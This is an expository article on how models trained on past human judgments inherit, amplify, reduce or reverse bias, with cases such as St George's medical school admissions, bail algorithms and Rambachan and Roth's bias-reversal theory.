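# Training Models on Biased Human Judgments

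## Past human judgments as training labels

Many computer models learn from records of past human judgments. A model that screens job applicants may learn from past hiring decisions, a model that values houses partly from past appraisals, and a chatbot from people's ratings of its answers. Developers use these records because they often have nothing better. If the people who made the judgments favoured one group without good reason, the model can learn that preference too. Its preference may differ in strength from theirs, and sometimes it favours a different group.

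St George's Hospital Medical School in London is an early and well-documented case. In the 1970s its assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70 percent of those interviewed got an offer, so most applicants' outcomes depended on the first reading of the form. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and himself an assessor, set out to automate that reading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how his colleagues chose, wrote a program with rules that imitated their choices, and in 1979 ran it alongside the human panel. The two agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 the program did all of the initial screening.

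The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted an average of three points from women. In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated such complaints, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) reported in *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial, that the school may have refused to interview as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin.

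Lowry and Macpherson held that the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced the selectors' existing bias. That is probably right, but the agreement rate alone does not establish it. If the program and the panel disagreed on 5 to 10 percent of 2,000 forms, they disagreed about 100 to 200 people a year, which is more than the 60 who may have been denied an interview because of discrimination. A program could match the panel that closely and still treat women slightly more or less harshly than the panel did. Settling the question would require comparing how the panel and the program each treated men and women of equal merit.

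Franglen wrote his rules by hand, whereas a modern system would fit them statistically to the school's old admission files. The same reasoning applies to both methods. Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2018 study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, treats those files as a clear example of biased training data.

### Labels and targets

A label is the answer attached to each training example, which the model learns to predict. At St George's, the examples were application forms and the labels were the panel's gradings. The target is what the school wanted to know, presumably which applicants would do well as medical students and later as doctors, but the school's files did not record this.

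*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) gives an example from university admissions. A university wants students who will succeed there. "Success" is too vague to record, so a developer picks something concrete, such as graduating within six years, and trains a model to predict that from school grades and test scores. There are now three quantities, which are the student's true success, the recorded outcome and the model's prediction. Only the recorded outcome and the prediction can be looked up and compared.

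Often even a rough outcome like graduation is missing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that success in a job is usually hard to define, and that an employer observes it only for the people it hired. Past evaluations are the obvious labels to train on because they exist for every applicant, including the rejected ones, and come from someone who read the whole file.

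The danger is label bias, a systematic gap between label and target that differs between groups. A panel that marks every applicant one point too low has no label bias, because the error is the same for every group.

### Bias and noise

Human judgments are also inconsistent, which is a different problem from bias. Suppose four readers score an application on a 12-point scale, and its true merit, which none of them can look up, is 8. They give it 6, 7, 9 and 10. Every score is wrong, but the average is 8. This scatter is noise. The same readers then score an application of equal merit from a woman, and they give it 5, 6, 8 and 9. The scatter is as wide as before, but the average is now 7. If readers generally score women's applications a point below their merit, that one-point gap is bias.

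The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote a book on noise with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, told Nesterak in the interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. For the man's file, the squared errors are 4, 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5, all from noise. For the woman's file, they are 9, 4, 0 and 1, with a mean of 3.5, of which 2.5 again comes from noise and 1 from the square of a one-point bias.

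A model trained on thousands of such scores tends towards the average score for files of a given kind, so much of the noise cancels out. A bias that most readers share does not cancel out, however many files the developer adds. Franglen got the consistency he wanted in that the program took no account of which assessor was on duty, but it also applied the deduction for a foreign name to every form that had one.

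Noise is much easier to measure than bias. An organisation can give the same case to several of its staff and compare their answers without knowing the correct one, which Kahneman calls a noise audit. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent on the same case, but they differed by about 55 percent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small, readable formulas could capture most magistrate judges' decisions, but that some judges differed substantially over similar defendants. Bias can't be measured this way, because the average error of a group of readers is unknown until their scores can be compared with some outside standard.

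Virginia Tech's current admissions process shows the difference in practice. Two people used to score each short essay, and the university called in a third when their scores differed by more than four points out of 12. Since 2025 a language model has replaced one of the two readers, and Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) says a second person now steps in when the model and the human differ by more than two points. Humans still make the admission decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. This kind of rule is good at catching noise but would miss any bias shared by the model and the human reader, since their scores would then agree. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions departments across the United States turning to AI to help read essays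 and transcripts, so the question of shared bias will come up elsewhere.

### Decision labels and outcome labels

The gradings at St George's were decision labels, meaning that they recorded what a person decided or judged. An outcome label records what happened afterwards, such as whether a student passed the final examinations, how much a salesperson sold, or what price a house fetched. Where both exist, the people who build the model choose between them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) strongly emphasizes this choice because algorithms are very sensitive to it and because, unlike a recruiter's motives, it can be inspected. Investigators can ask what outcome the developers told the algorithm to predict.

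Outcome labels exclude the judge's opinion, but they can have their own biases. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of criminal sentencing. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only whether the police caught him. They cite evidence that black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same crime. If so, rearrest data overstate black defendants' reoffending. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds the example of medical records, where a missing diagnosis may mean good health or poor access to a doctor.

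An accurately recorded outcome can also be the wrong thing to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer staff live further out and depend on bad public transport, they will be late more often. If people of immigrant background are also poorer on average, the label will count against them, even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else. This can happen with accurate attendance records and without anyone misjudging an employee.

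Another weakness of outcome labels, known as selective labels, is that the outcome often exists only for people whom somebody selected. St George's could have checked how its students fared, but it could not learn how the applicants it rejected would have done.

### Inherit, amplify, reduce, reverse

Saying what a model did with the bias in its labels requires two measurements in the same units, one for the judges and one for the model. Each is the average difference in treatment between members of different groups who are equal on the target. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, write this down for decisions about bail. Let T be 1 if the algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and let Q be 1 if that defendant, once released, would fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. Then

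Δ = Σ P(Q = q) × { P(T = 1 | white, Q = q) − P(T = 1 | Black, Q = q) },

with the sum running over q = 0 and q = 1. The part in braces compares white and Black defendants who would behave in the same way, and the weights reflect how common each kind of behaviour is among all defendants. The measure takes no interest in motive, or in whether race is among the algorithm's inputs.

The four possible results follow from comparing the two gaps. Take a panel that scores women one point below men of equal merit:

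| Result | Model's gap between men and women of equal merit |
|---|---|
| Inherit | About one point against women |
| Amplify | Clearly more than one point against women, say 1.5 |
| Reduce | Clearly less than one point against women, say 0.4, or none |
| Reverse | A gap against men, say 0.3 |

The raw difference between groups is a poor substitute for this yardstick. In New York City, Arnold and his co-authors trained an algorithm to predict misconduct before trial and found that it recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct the gap was 7.9 points. That is 76 percent of the raw figure, which therefore overstated the gap by nearly a third. The same economists had already applied the idea to the city's human judges: Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination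 in Bail Decisions*, attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in actual release rates to discrimination. (Those two shares do not show whether the algorithm was worse than the judges, because they are shares of different totals.)

*Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get in, partly because they had weaker qualifications and applied later. After the researchers allowed for education and some other predictors, they were still 1.46 times less likely to get in (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74).

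Raw figures can hide a bias or exaggerate it. If the women who apply are on average one point better than the men, a panel that docks women a point will give both sexes the same average score, and a model that copies the panel will look unbiased. St George's itself looked good on the raw figures, since about 12 percent of its students had non-European names, against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring because of what it might imply about the other schools. They also noted that such a percentage means little without the percentage among applicants.

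The word "amplify" has a second meaning in this literature. Yeom and Tschantz use "disparity amplification" to mean that the gap in a model's outputs exceeds the true difference between the groups. If male and female applicants to St George's were equally good on average, a program that exactly copied the panel's treatment of women would amplify disparity in this sense, even though it added nothing to the disparity in the panel's own decisions.

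### When the judgments are all there is

Measuring bias in judgments requires the target, but people train models on judgments mostly because they don't have the target. Suppose that in a set of old scores, women average one point less than men. The applicants may have been equally good and the panel docked the women a point, or the panel may have been fair and the women's applications weaker in some respect that the readers could see but the database didn't record. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is any model trained on them. Researchers have formally proved that biased and unbiased accounts can fit the same labels, and the same ambiguity arises in real disputes. Isley and colleagues point out that Amazon's résumé tool, which marked down terms like "women's", may have learned to do so from biased hiring or from a lack of other job-relevant facts.

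An analyst therefore has to assume something about how biased the labels are. Yeom and Tschantz examine two assumptions that Friedler and colleagues had named earlier. Under "We're All Equal", the groups do not differ on the true quantity, so any gap in the labels is bias, and it is natural to require that the model give favourable results to each group at the same rate. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the labels are correct, and it is natural to require equal error rates. So people who agree on what discrimination is can disagree about whether a model discriminates, because they hold different beliefs about the data. Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and they propose a range of intermediate ones with a parameter for how biased the data are. This is more realistic, but the analyst has to get the parameter's value from somewhere other than the labels.

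At St George's, the evidence of bias came from the program itself. Investigators could read its rules, which subtracted points directly for an applicant's name, so two otherwise identical forms would have received different scores. They didn't need to know how good the applicants were to establish this. A model fitted to the full text of applications has no such rule to read, but researchers can run an equivalent test by submitting the same application twice and changing only the signs of gender or race, so that the two versions have equal merit. The test measures the reaction to the signals that the researcher changes, so it can miss a penalty that works through a school or a postcode.

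Researchers can also make up for the missing target in other ways. In a formal model, they stipulate the true values and derive what follows. In an experiment, they can treat a set of scores as correct, add a bias of known size, and measure how much of it the trained model reproduces, though the result applies to real bias only to the extent that the added bias resembles it. A hiring trial can show how well candidates perform when recruiters would have passed them over. Sale prices offer a check on appraisals, if buyers are not biased themselves. In New York, where courts assign bail judges to cases more or less at random, lenient judges release people whom stricter ones would have detained, and researchers can use those people's later conduct to estimate what the detained would have done. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses this information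 to build algorithms that removed the gap between equally risky defendants and also predicted misconduct more accurately. Where two labels exist for the same people, researchers can train one model on each and see how much of the gap depends on the choice of label.

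## How bias in a judge's scores passes into a model

Suppose a university fits a model to a panel's past scores and ranks new applicants by the scores it predicts the panel would have given them. With enough data, the model's prediction for an applicant is the panel's average score for applicants with the same recorded inputs. The amount of the panel's bias in that average depends on what the inputs contain, and Isley and colleagues derived a formula for that amount.

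They measure a model's bias with the paired test described earlier, as its average score for the male versions of the files minus its average score for the female ones. Let B be the amount that the panel adds to an applicant's true score (negative if the panel takes points away), and let π be the probability that a file with given inputs comes from a man. If B depends only on the applicant's group and on chance, then

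model's bias = baseline bias + (E[B | man] − E[B | woman]) × (E[π, male versions] − E[π, female versions]).

The baseline bias is the gap the model would show if it had learned from the true scores. The first bracket is the label bias. The second bracket, which we can call the group signal, measures how strongly the inputs reveal the applicant's group. It is 0 if the male and female versions look equally likely to come from a man, and 1 if the inputs always reveal the group.

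If a panel scores men correctly on average and gives women one point too little, the label bias is 1. When the male versions look 95 percent likely to come from a man and the female versions 5 percent, the group signal is 0.9. With no baseline bias, the model then favours men by 0.9 points. With fainter cues, and probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, it favours them by only 0.2 points.

When the inputs leave some doubt about whether a man or a woman wrote a file, the panel's average deduction for files like it is one point times the probability that the writer is a woman, and a well-fitted model subtracts that amount. A file that looks 95 percent likely to be a woman's loses 0.95 points, and one that looks equally likely to be a man's or a woman's loses 0.5, whoever wrote it. The model therefore also deducts points from men whose files resemble women's, although the panel did not.

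The assumption about B is strong. It fails if the panel marks down only women in engineering, or marks down mothers more than other women, and the result then also depends on how well the inputs identify those people. Isley and colleagues expect the main conclusion to hold more widely, and recent theory supports them. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) studied linear models that learn from imperfect supervisors and showed that a supervisor's error matters to the extent that the model can express it through its own inputs. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two imaginary worlds, but the model they train has an error of 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction that the model can represent.

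### Deleting the group variable

Removing the gender column helps only to the extent that it makes an applicant's group harder to infer. At St George's, surname and place of birth were enough to stand in for race. A model that reads whole applications can draw on far more information of this kind.

Isley and colleagues tested this with applications to a master's programme in public policy. They left gender out and converted the documents into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. A simple model could still recover gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6 percent. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 50 percent.) When the researchers replaced names, pronouns, titles and other open cues with neutral wording, the AUC fell to 81.2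 percent, still well above chance.

The paired test can't detect bias that remains after redaction. Redaction turns the male and female versions of a file into the same text, so they get the same score and the measured bias is exactly zero. But the files of real men and women also differ in subtler ways that redaction doesn't remove, and a model can learn to apply the panel's deduction based on those differences. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that the sexes are equally numerous and that the evidence about gender follows two overlapping bell curves, one for each sex. An AUC of 81.2 percent then means that the estimated probability of being male is about 0.3 higher for the average man than for the average woman. A one-point label bias would therefore lower the average woman's score by about 0.3 points relative to the average man's, even though the model passes the paired test perfectly.

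### Bias from missing inputs

The baseline bias can be large even when every label is fair. Suppose that public service is worth two points on the true scale, that 50 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men have done some, and that the groups are otherwise equal. The database has no record of public service but contains cues to gender. Women's true scores are then 0.4 points higher on average, and the model can capture this difference only through those cues. With a group signal of 0.9, changing a file from male to female raises its score by 0.36 points. A man with years of public service therefore scores below a woman with the same record and an otherwise identical file.

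Isley and colleagues show that a linear model's bias in the paired test is the sum of each input's shift between the two versions of a file multiplied by that input's weight in the model. An input that stands in for a missing fact gets a weight it shouldn't have. In their data, a model trained on the programme's real scores, which run from 4 to 20, favoured women by 0.67 points. The bias almost disappeared when they added a richer set of inputs, including facts about academic record that the embeddings had captured poorly. This is good evidence that missing inputs caused the bias, since biased scores would still have produced a gap.

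Both kinds of bias can be present at once and partly cancel. If the panel in the invented example also docks women one point, the model's bias is −0.36 + 0.9, or 0.54 points in favour of men. An auditor who saw only that figure might conclude that the panel had a half-point bias, or that the model had halved a larger bias.

Whether to delete gender in such a case depends on the sizes of the two effects. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show that leaving an input out makes a model more accurate about the target when, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input is positively related to the target and negatively related to the label, or the other way round. In the example, women are truly 0.4 points better than men with the same recorded inputs, but the panel scores them 0.6 points below those men. The signs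 differ, so the university should drop gender. If the panel docked women only 0.2 points, its scores would still put them 0.2 points ahead. The signs would then match, and dropping gender would make the predictions worse.

The main example in that paper is about arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same record there, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on how people behave, a model that includes it will predict arrests better and crime worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that this can't happen when the labels differ from the truth only by independent noise. In that case extra inputs generally help, which is the usual advice in machine learning. It is hard to tell in practice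 whether an input will help, because a developer can calculate how it relates to the label but has to assume how it relates to the target.

### Why a model can beat the judge it copies

People noticed long before modern machine learning that a model of a judge's decisions can be better than the judge. In 1923 Henry Wallace proposed using linear formulas to work out what expert corn judges were thinking. By the 1960s psychologists were fitting such formulas to the decisions of clinicians and other professionals.

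The best-known test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores to their ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. 86 percent of these formulas predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the psychologist they were fitted to. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72 percent were still more accurate.

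The average formula's predictions correlated 0.31 with the diagnoses, a modest gain over the average psychologist's 0.28. According to Goldberg's breakdown, the psychologists followed their own formulas imperfectly, with an average correlation of 0.77, and that inconsistency alone would have cut their accuracy from 0.31 to about 0.24. They made up some of the loss by noticing patterns that a weighted sum can't express.

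Goldberg's other comparison supports the idea that the formulas worked by removing noise. He averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which removes most of the noise without any modelling, and the averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to these averages had little noise left to remove, and its correlation was slightly lower, at 0.33.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed this method under the name "bootstrapping". In all five data sets it compared, models of the judges did better than the judges. But formulas with random weights, given only the right direction for each input, did about as well as those models on average, and formulas with equal weights did better than the models every time. For example, when Illinois graduate students predicted other students' grades, their predictions correlated 0.33 with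 the real grades, compared with 0.50 for models of their judgments, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights. So much of a model's advantage may come from combining sensible inputs consistently, and little from the particular weights it takes from the judge. A developer who copies those weights may therefore take on the judge's prejudices and gain little accuracy.

Later studies mostly agree that modelling the judge helps a little. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 52 judgment tasks and found that the model did better than the judge in 42 of them. The average gain in correlation was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts.

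None of this removes a bias that the judges share. Goldberg himself quoted a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too. Scores can become more accurate without becoming less biased. The four readers described earlier scored a woman's application a point too low on average. A model that predicts their average cuts the mean squared error from 3.5 to 1, but its score is still a full point too low.

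Present-day language models work in a similar way when they give the most probable answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and another on games between players rated no higher than 1300. Both models played at about 1500 when they almost always chose the move they rated most likely. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move a given player would make. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts. A model that learned from them answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly, because the right answer came up about 20 times in 100 while the wrong ones were spread over many alternatives.

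That result depends on the experts making their mistakes independently, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions. If 20 of the 100 experts knew a fact and 30 believed the same falsehood, the model would repeat the falsehood. Comparing the experts with one another wouldn't reveal the problem either. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors carry no information about an error that they all have in common. (Noise in past decisions can help a model in another way, by giving it a chance to learn about people whom a consistent judge would have rejected, as Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues for hiring.)

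### How a selection bar enlarges the gap

Because a model averages out the noise in judges' scores, it can have exactly the same gap in scores as the judges and still produce a much larger gap in decisions than they do.

Suppose quality in groups A and B follows the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each judge's score is the person's quality plus independent noise, also with variance 1, and the judges take 0.5 points off everyone in group B. Within each group, the scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. If the passing score is 1.81, 10 percent of group A and about 5.1 percent of group B pass.

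Suppose a model is then fitted to those scores, with inputs that include the applicant's group and facts that predict half of the variance in quality. The model learns the full 0.5-point deduction because it can link the deduction to the group. Its predictions vary much less than the judges' scores, with a standard deviation of 0.71, because they exclude the noise and the half of the variation in quality that the inputs don't capture. Almost nobody would clear the old bar, so the employer lowers it to 0.91 to pass 10 percent of group A again. At that bar, only about 2.3 percent of group B pass.

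The deduction is still half a point, but that is now about 0.7 of a standard deviation, up from about a third. Because the groups are equal in quality, the difference in pass rates is also the average difference in treatment between equally good people. It rises from 4.9 to 7.7 percentage points. In the terms set out earlier, the model inherits the bias when we compare scores but amplifies it when we compare decisions.

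The worse the inputs predict quality, the larger the effect:

| Who scores the applicants | Standard deviation of scores within a group | Share of group B that passes when 10 percent of group A does |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 1.41 | 5.1 percent |
| Model that predicts all of the variance in quality | 1.00 | 3.7 percent |
| Model that predicts half | 0.71 | 2.3 percent |
| Model that predicts a tenth | 0.32 | 0.2 percent |

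Even the model that predicts quality perfectly passes fewer members of group B than the judges do, because the judges' random errors had raised some of their scores above the cutoff and the model makes no such errors. Fixing the total number of places, instead of group A's pass rate, makes little difference. If the groups are the same size and the employer takes as many people as the judges did, the model that predicts half of the variance passes about 12 percent of group A and 3 percent of group B.

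Yes-or-no decisions can produce the same effect without a cutoff score. Suppose that judges accept 55 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B, and that nothing else in the inputs helps predict their decisions. A model that predicts the more likely decision for each applicant will accept everyone in A and nobody in B. Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a similar effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces. Half the sets were sad on average and half were happy, but the participants called 53 percent of them sad. A neural network trained on their answers called 65 percent of new sets sad.

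To test whether noise was responsible, the researchers trained the network again on two artificial sets of labels, each with the same three-point tilt towards "sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the tilt in the network's answers stayed at three points. When the labels were otherwise random, the network called every set of faces sad. This tilt applied to all the faces rather than to one group, but a model could exaggerate a tilt in the same way within any group it can recognise from its inputs.

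A model trained entirely on biased scores can still make unbiased decisions if its inputs carry no information about the group. In the example with the bar, this happens if the judges' scores stay the same but the group is removed from the inputs and the remaining facts are distributed identically in A and B. The model then can't distinguish the people whose scores the judges reduced from everyone else. If the groups are equally large, it lowers everyone's score by the average deduction, 0.25 points. This changes nobody's rank, so a bar that passes 10 percent of group A also passes 10 percent of group B.

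This is hard to arrange in practice, because facts that bear on merit are often more common in one group. Isley and colleagues give public service as an example and warn that biased labels can distort the weight a model puts on it. In the earlier example, half the women and 30 percent of the men had done public service. Suppose the university now records it and removes every other clue to gender. With equal numbers of men and women, about 63 percent of the applicants with public service are women, against 42 percent of those without. If the panel docks women one point, the model gives public service about 1.8 points instead of 2. Men and women who have done it both lose a little, but the bias lowers the average woman's score by only about 0.04 points relative to the average man's.

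## When biased decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

An employer that distrusts its recruiters' past scores can train a model on outcomes instead, such as how well its employees performed. The recruiters still affect the data because they decided whose performance the firm could observe, which is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier. Police officers likewise affect records of contraband by choosing whom to search.

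Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, developed a theory in which the more a manager discriminates against a group, the more a model trained on the performance of that manager's hires favours the group. They call this bias reversal. It contradicts the common expectation that any bias in such data will carry over into the model ("bias in, bias out").

### A hiring example

Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both group A and group B, and an employee's performance equals their ability. A manager can judge ability accurately in an interview, but the firm's database lists only each applicant's group. She hires members of group A if their ability is at least 0.5, and members of group B only if it is at least 0.7.

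The firm then trains a model on its employees' performance. Employees from group A have abilities between 0.5 and 1, averaging 0.75, and those from group B have abilities between 0.7 and 1, averaging 0.85. The model's only input is the group, so it predicts 0.75 for every applicant from A and 0.85 for every applicant from B. It therefore favours B, even though the groups are equally able and the manager favoured A.

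The result changes if the firm picks a different label. It could train the model to predict whether the manager would hire an applicant, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. Or it could keep the rejected applicants in the data and enter their performance as zero, which gives averages of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for A and 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 for B. Both of these models favour A, as the manager did.

| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
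|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Those hired | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The hiring decision | All applicants | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Performance, with zero for those not hired | All applicants | 0.375 | 0.255 |

Medical researchers often make a mistake similar to entering zeros for rejected applicants when they count patients without a test result as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024) explain in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that a model trained this way underestimates the risk in groups that doctors test too rarely, such as women for cardiovascular disease. The model may then recommend fewer tests for women, which continues the undertesting.

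### Why the result holds more generally

Rambachan and Roth's model has four ingredients. Y is the outcome, here an employee's performance. X stands for the facts in the database, and U for whatever the manager sees that the database lacks, such as the impression an applicant makes in an interview. R is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The manager uses all of this information to estimate each applicant's performance, and hires the applicant if

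E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR.

Here c is the ordinary bar (0.5 in the example) and τ is the extra amount the manager demands from the disadvantaged group (0.2 in the example). Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The manager estimates performance correctly but acts as if hiring someone from that group had an additional drawback, perhaps out of dislike.

To see the effect of τ, consider all the applicants from the disadvantaged group who look the same in the database. Let m be their average performance if the firm hired all of them. Let V be how much the unrecorded information changes the manager's estimate for a particular person, so that her estimate is m + V. She hires that person if V is at least t, where t = c + τ − m. A more biased manager has a larger τ and therefore a larger t.

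A model trained on the performance of those hired predicts m plus the average V among people whose V is at least t. When t goes up, the people with the lowest V drop out, so the average rises or stays the same. The prediction for the disadvantaged group therefore never falls as the manager becomes more biased. The other group's bar doesn't contain τ, so its prediction doesn't change. If the firm hires everyone whose predicted performance exceeds a fixed cutoff, it will hire at least as many people from the disadvantaged group as if the manager had been fairer.

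A model that predicts the hiring decision learns the share of people whose V is at least t, which falls or stays the same as t rises. The average of the third label also falls, because the firm now enters zero for everyone the higher bar excludes, and their expected performance was at least c. With both of these labels, the training data include all the applicants, and the manager's bias changes the values recorded for them. With the first label, every record is correct, and her bias affects only whose records the firm has.

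The same argument applies to police searches, except that discrimination there produces more records instead of fewer. Officers who are biased against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion. These additional searches find contraband less often, which lowers a model's predicted risk for Black people. If officers searched every Black pedestrian but only the more suspicious white pedestrians, the model's predictions would be right on average for Black people and too high for white people.

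Reversal can also hurt a group that past decision-makers favoured. If the manager in the example had hired members of group B with abilities as low as 0.3, the average performance of those hired would have been 0.65, and the model would have ranked group B below group A. Rambachan and Roth see a similar risk in data from employers that practised affirmative action.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

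Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with data from Stop, Question and Frisk, a programme under which New York police stopped and sometimes searched people on the street. The data cover 2008 to 2013 and include over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. The researchers used only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search, since the data show whether a person was carrying contraband only if police searched them.

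The researchers treated a person's age, sex and build, and the time and place of the stop, as the recorded facts. Officers had also given a reason for each stop, such as carrying a suspicious object, but the researchers treated these reasons as unrecorded information that an officer would know and the final model would not.

They split the searches at random into two parts. With the first part, they fitted a model that predicted contraband from all the information, including the officers' reasons. They then used its predictions for the second part as the suspicions of an imaginary officer. They kept a search in the data if the predicted chance of contraband was above a threshold, and otherwise treated the person as if they had not been searched. To make the imaginary officer biased, they set a lower threshold for Black people than for white people. They always kept half of the searches but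 varied the share that involved Black people from 80 to 95 percent.

Finally, they trained a model on each of the three labels without the officers' reasons, and checked how many Black people it placed in the riskier half. As the artificial bias increased, the model that predicted contraband among those searched placed fewer Black people there, while the model that predicted searches and the model whose label counted unsearched people as carrying nothing both placed more.

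This shows that the effect can persist with ordinary regression models and a finite data set, even though the theory assumes a perfect predictor. It is much weaker evidence about real policing, because the researchers programmed their simulated officer to follow the theory's threshold rule, and real officers may not. They also started from searches that real officers had chosen to make, so any bias in those choices was present at every level of artificial bias.

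### More favourable does not mean fair

According to the theorem, a model trained on a biased manager's hires will be more favourable to the disadvantaged group than one trained on a fairer manager's hires, but that group may still get worse treatment than the other group. Rambachan and Roth explicitly take no position on whether a given model is fair.

For example, suppose the manager learns less from interviewing applicants from group B. Their abilities still range from 0 to 1, but her estimates for them are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75. If she applied a bar of 0.5 to everyone, the model would predict 0.75 for group A and 0.625 for group B. If she raises the bar for B to 0.7, the prediction for B rises to 0.725. Her bias has helped group B, consistent with the theorem, but the model still ranks B below A although the groups are equally able.

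This could easily happen in practice. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites an eastern European study in which hiring managers paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names. A manager who barely reads some people's applications will learn less about them. The manager may also hold them to a higher bar, but the theory covers only the higher bar. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgments that are noisier for one group, could lead to different conclusions.

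The outcome must also be free of bias. If supervisors in the first example rated employees from group B 0.15 below their true performance, the model would predict 0.70 for B and favour A again. Any deduction of more than 0.10 would make the model favour A. For police searches, the label would be biased if officers planted evidence on Black people or ignored what they found on white people.

Random error in the manager's estimates is less of a problem. Rambachan and Roth prove that the result for performance still holds if the errors are unrelated to everything else and follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve. But if the errors are so large that she is practically hiring at random, her hires from group B are no better than other applicants from group B, and holding that group to a higher standard changes little.

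### Leaving out the group

In the first example, the model favours group B only because its inputs include group membership. If the firm deleted group membership from the database and nothing else revealed it, the model would predict the same performance for everyone, about 0.79 if the groups were equally large. If the other inputs revealed group membership perfectly, deleting it would change nothing and the reversal would remain. The disadvantaged group therefore benefits here if the model can reconstruct group membership, although people usually worry that this will lead a model to discriminate.

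When the inputs reveal group membership imperfectly, more bias against one group can help the other group more. Rambachan and Roth give an abstract example that can be translated to hiring. Suppose most members of group A went to one college and most members of group B to another, and the firm records the college but not the group. Suppose also that the manager's higher bar for group B affects only the few members of B who went to A's college, because no one else in group B is close to it. She rejects the weaker of those few, so the average performance of her hires from A's college goes up. The model then raises its predictions for everyone from that college, most of whom belong to group A.

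### Whether the unrecorded information matters

The reversal depends on the manager having useful information that is missing from the model's data. If the database in the first example had included ability, the model would have predicted a performance of 0.8 for anyone with an ability of 0.8, regardless of their group.

This condition seems to have been missing at a Fortune 500 company that Li and colleagues studied. They looked at how the company chose applicants to interview for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science, and trained a model on past interviewees to predict who would receive and accept an offer. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 percent of those the company's screeners selected, but would have made up only 4.2 percent of those the model selected.

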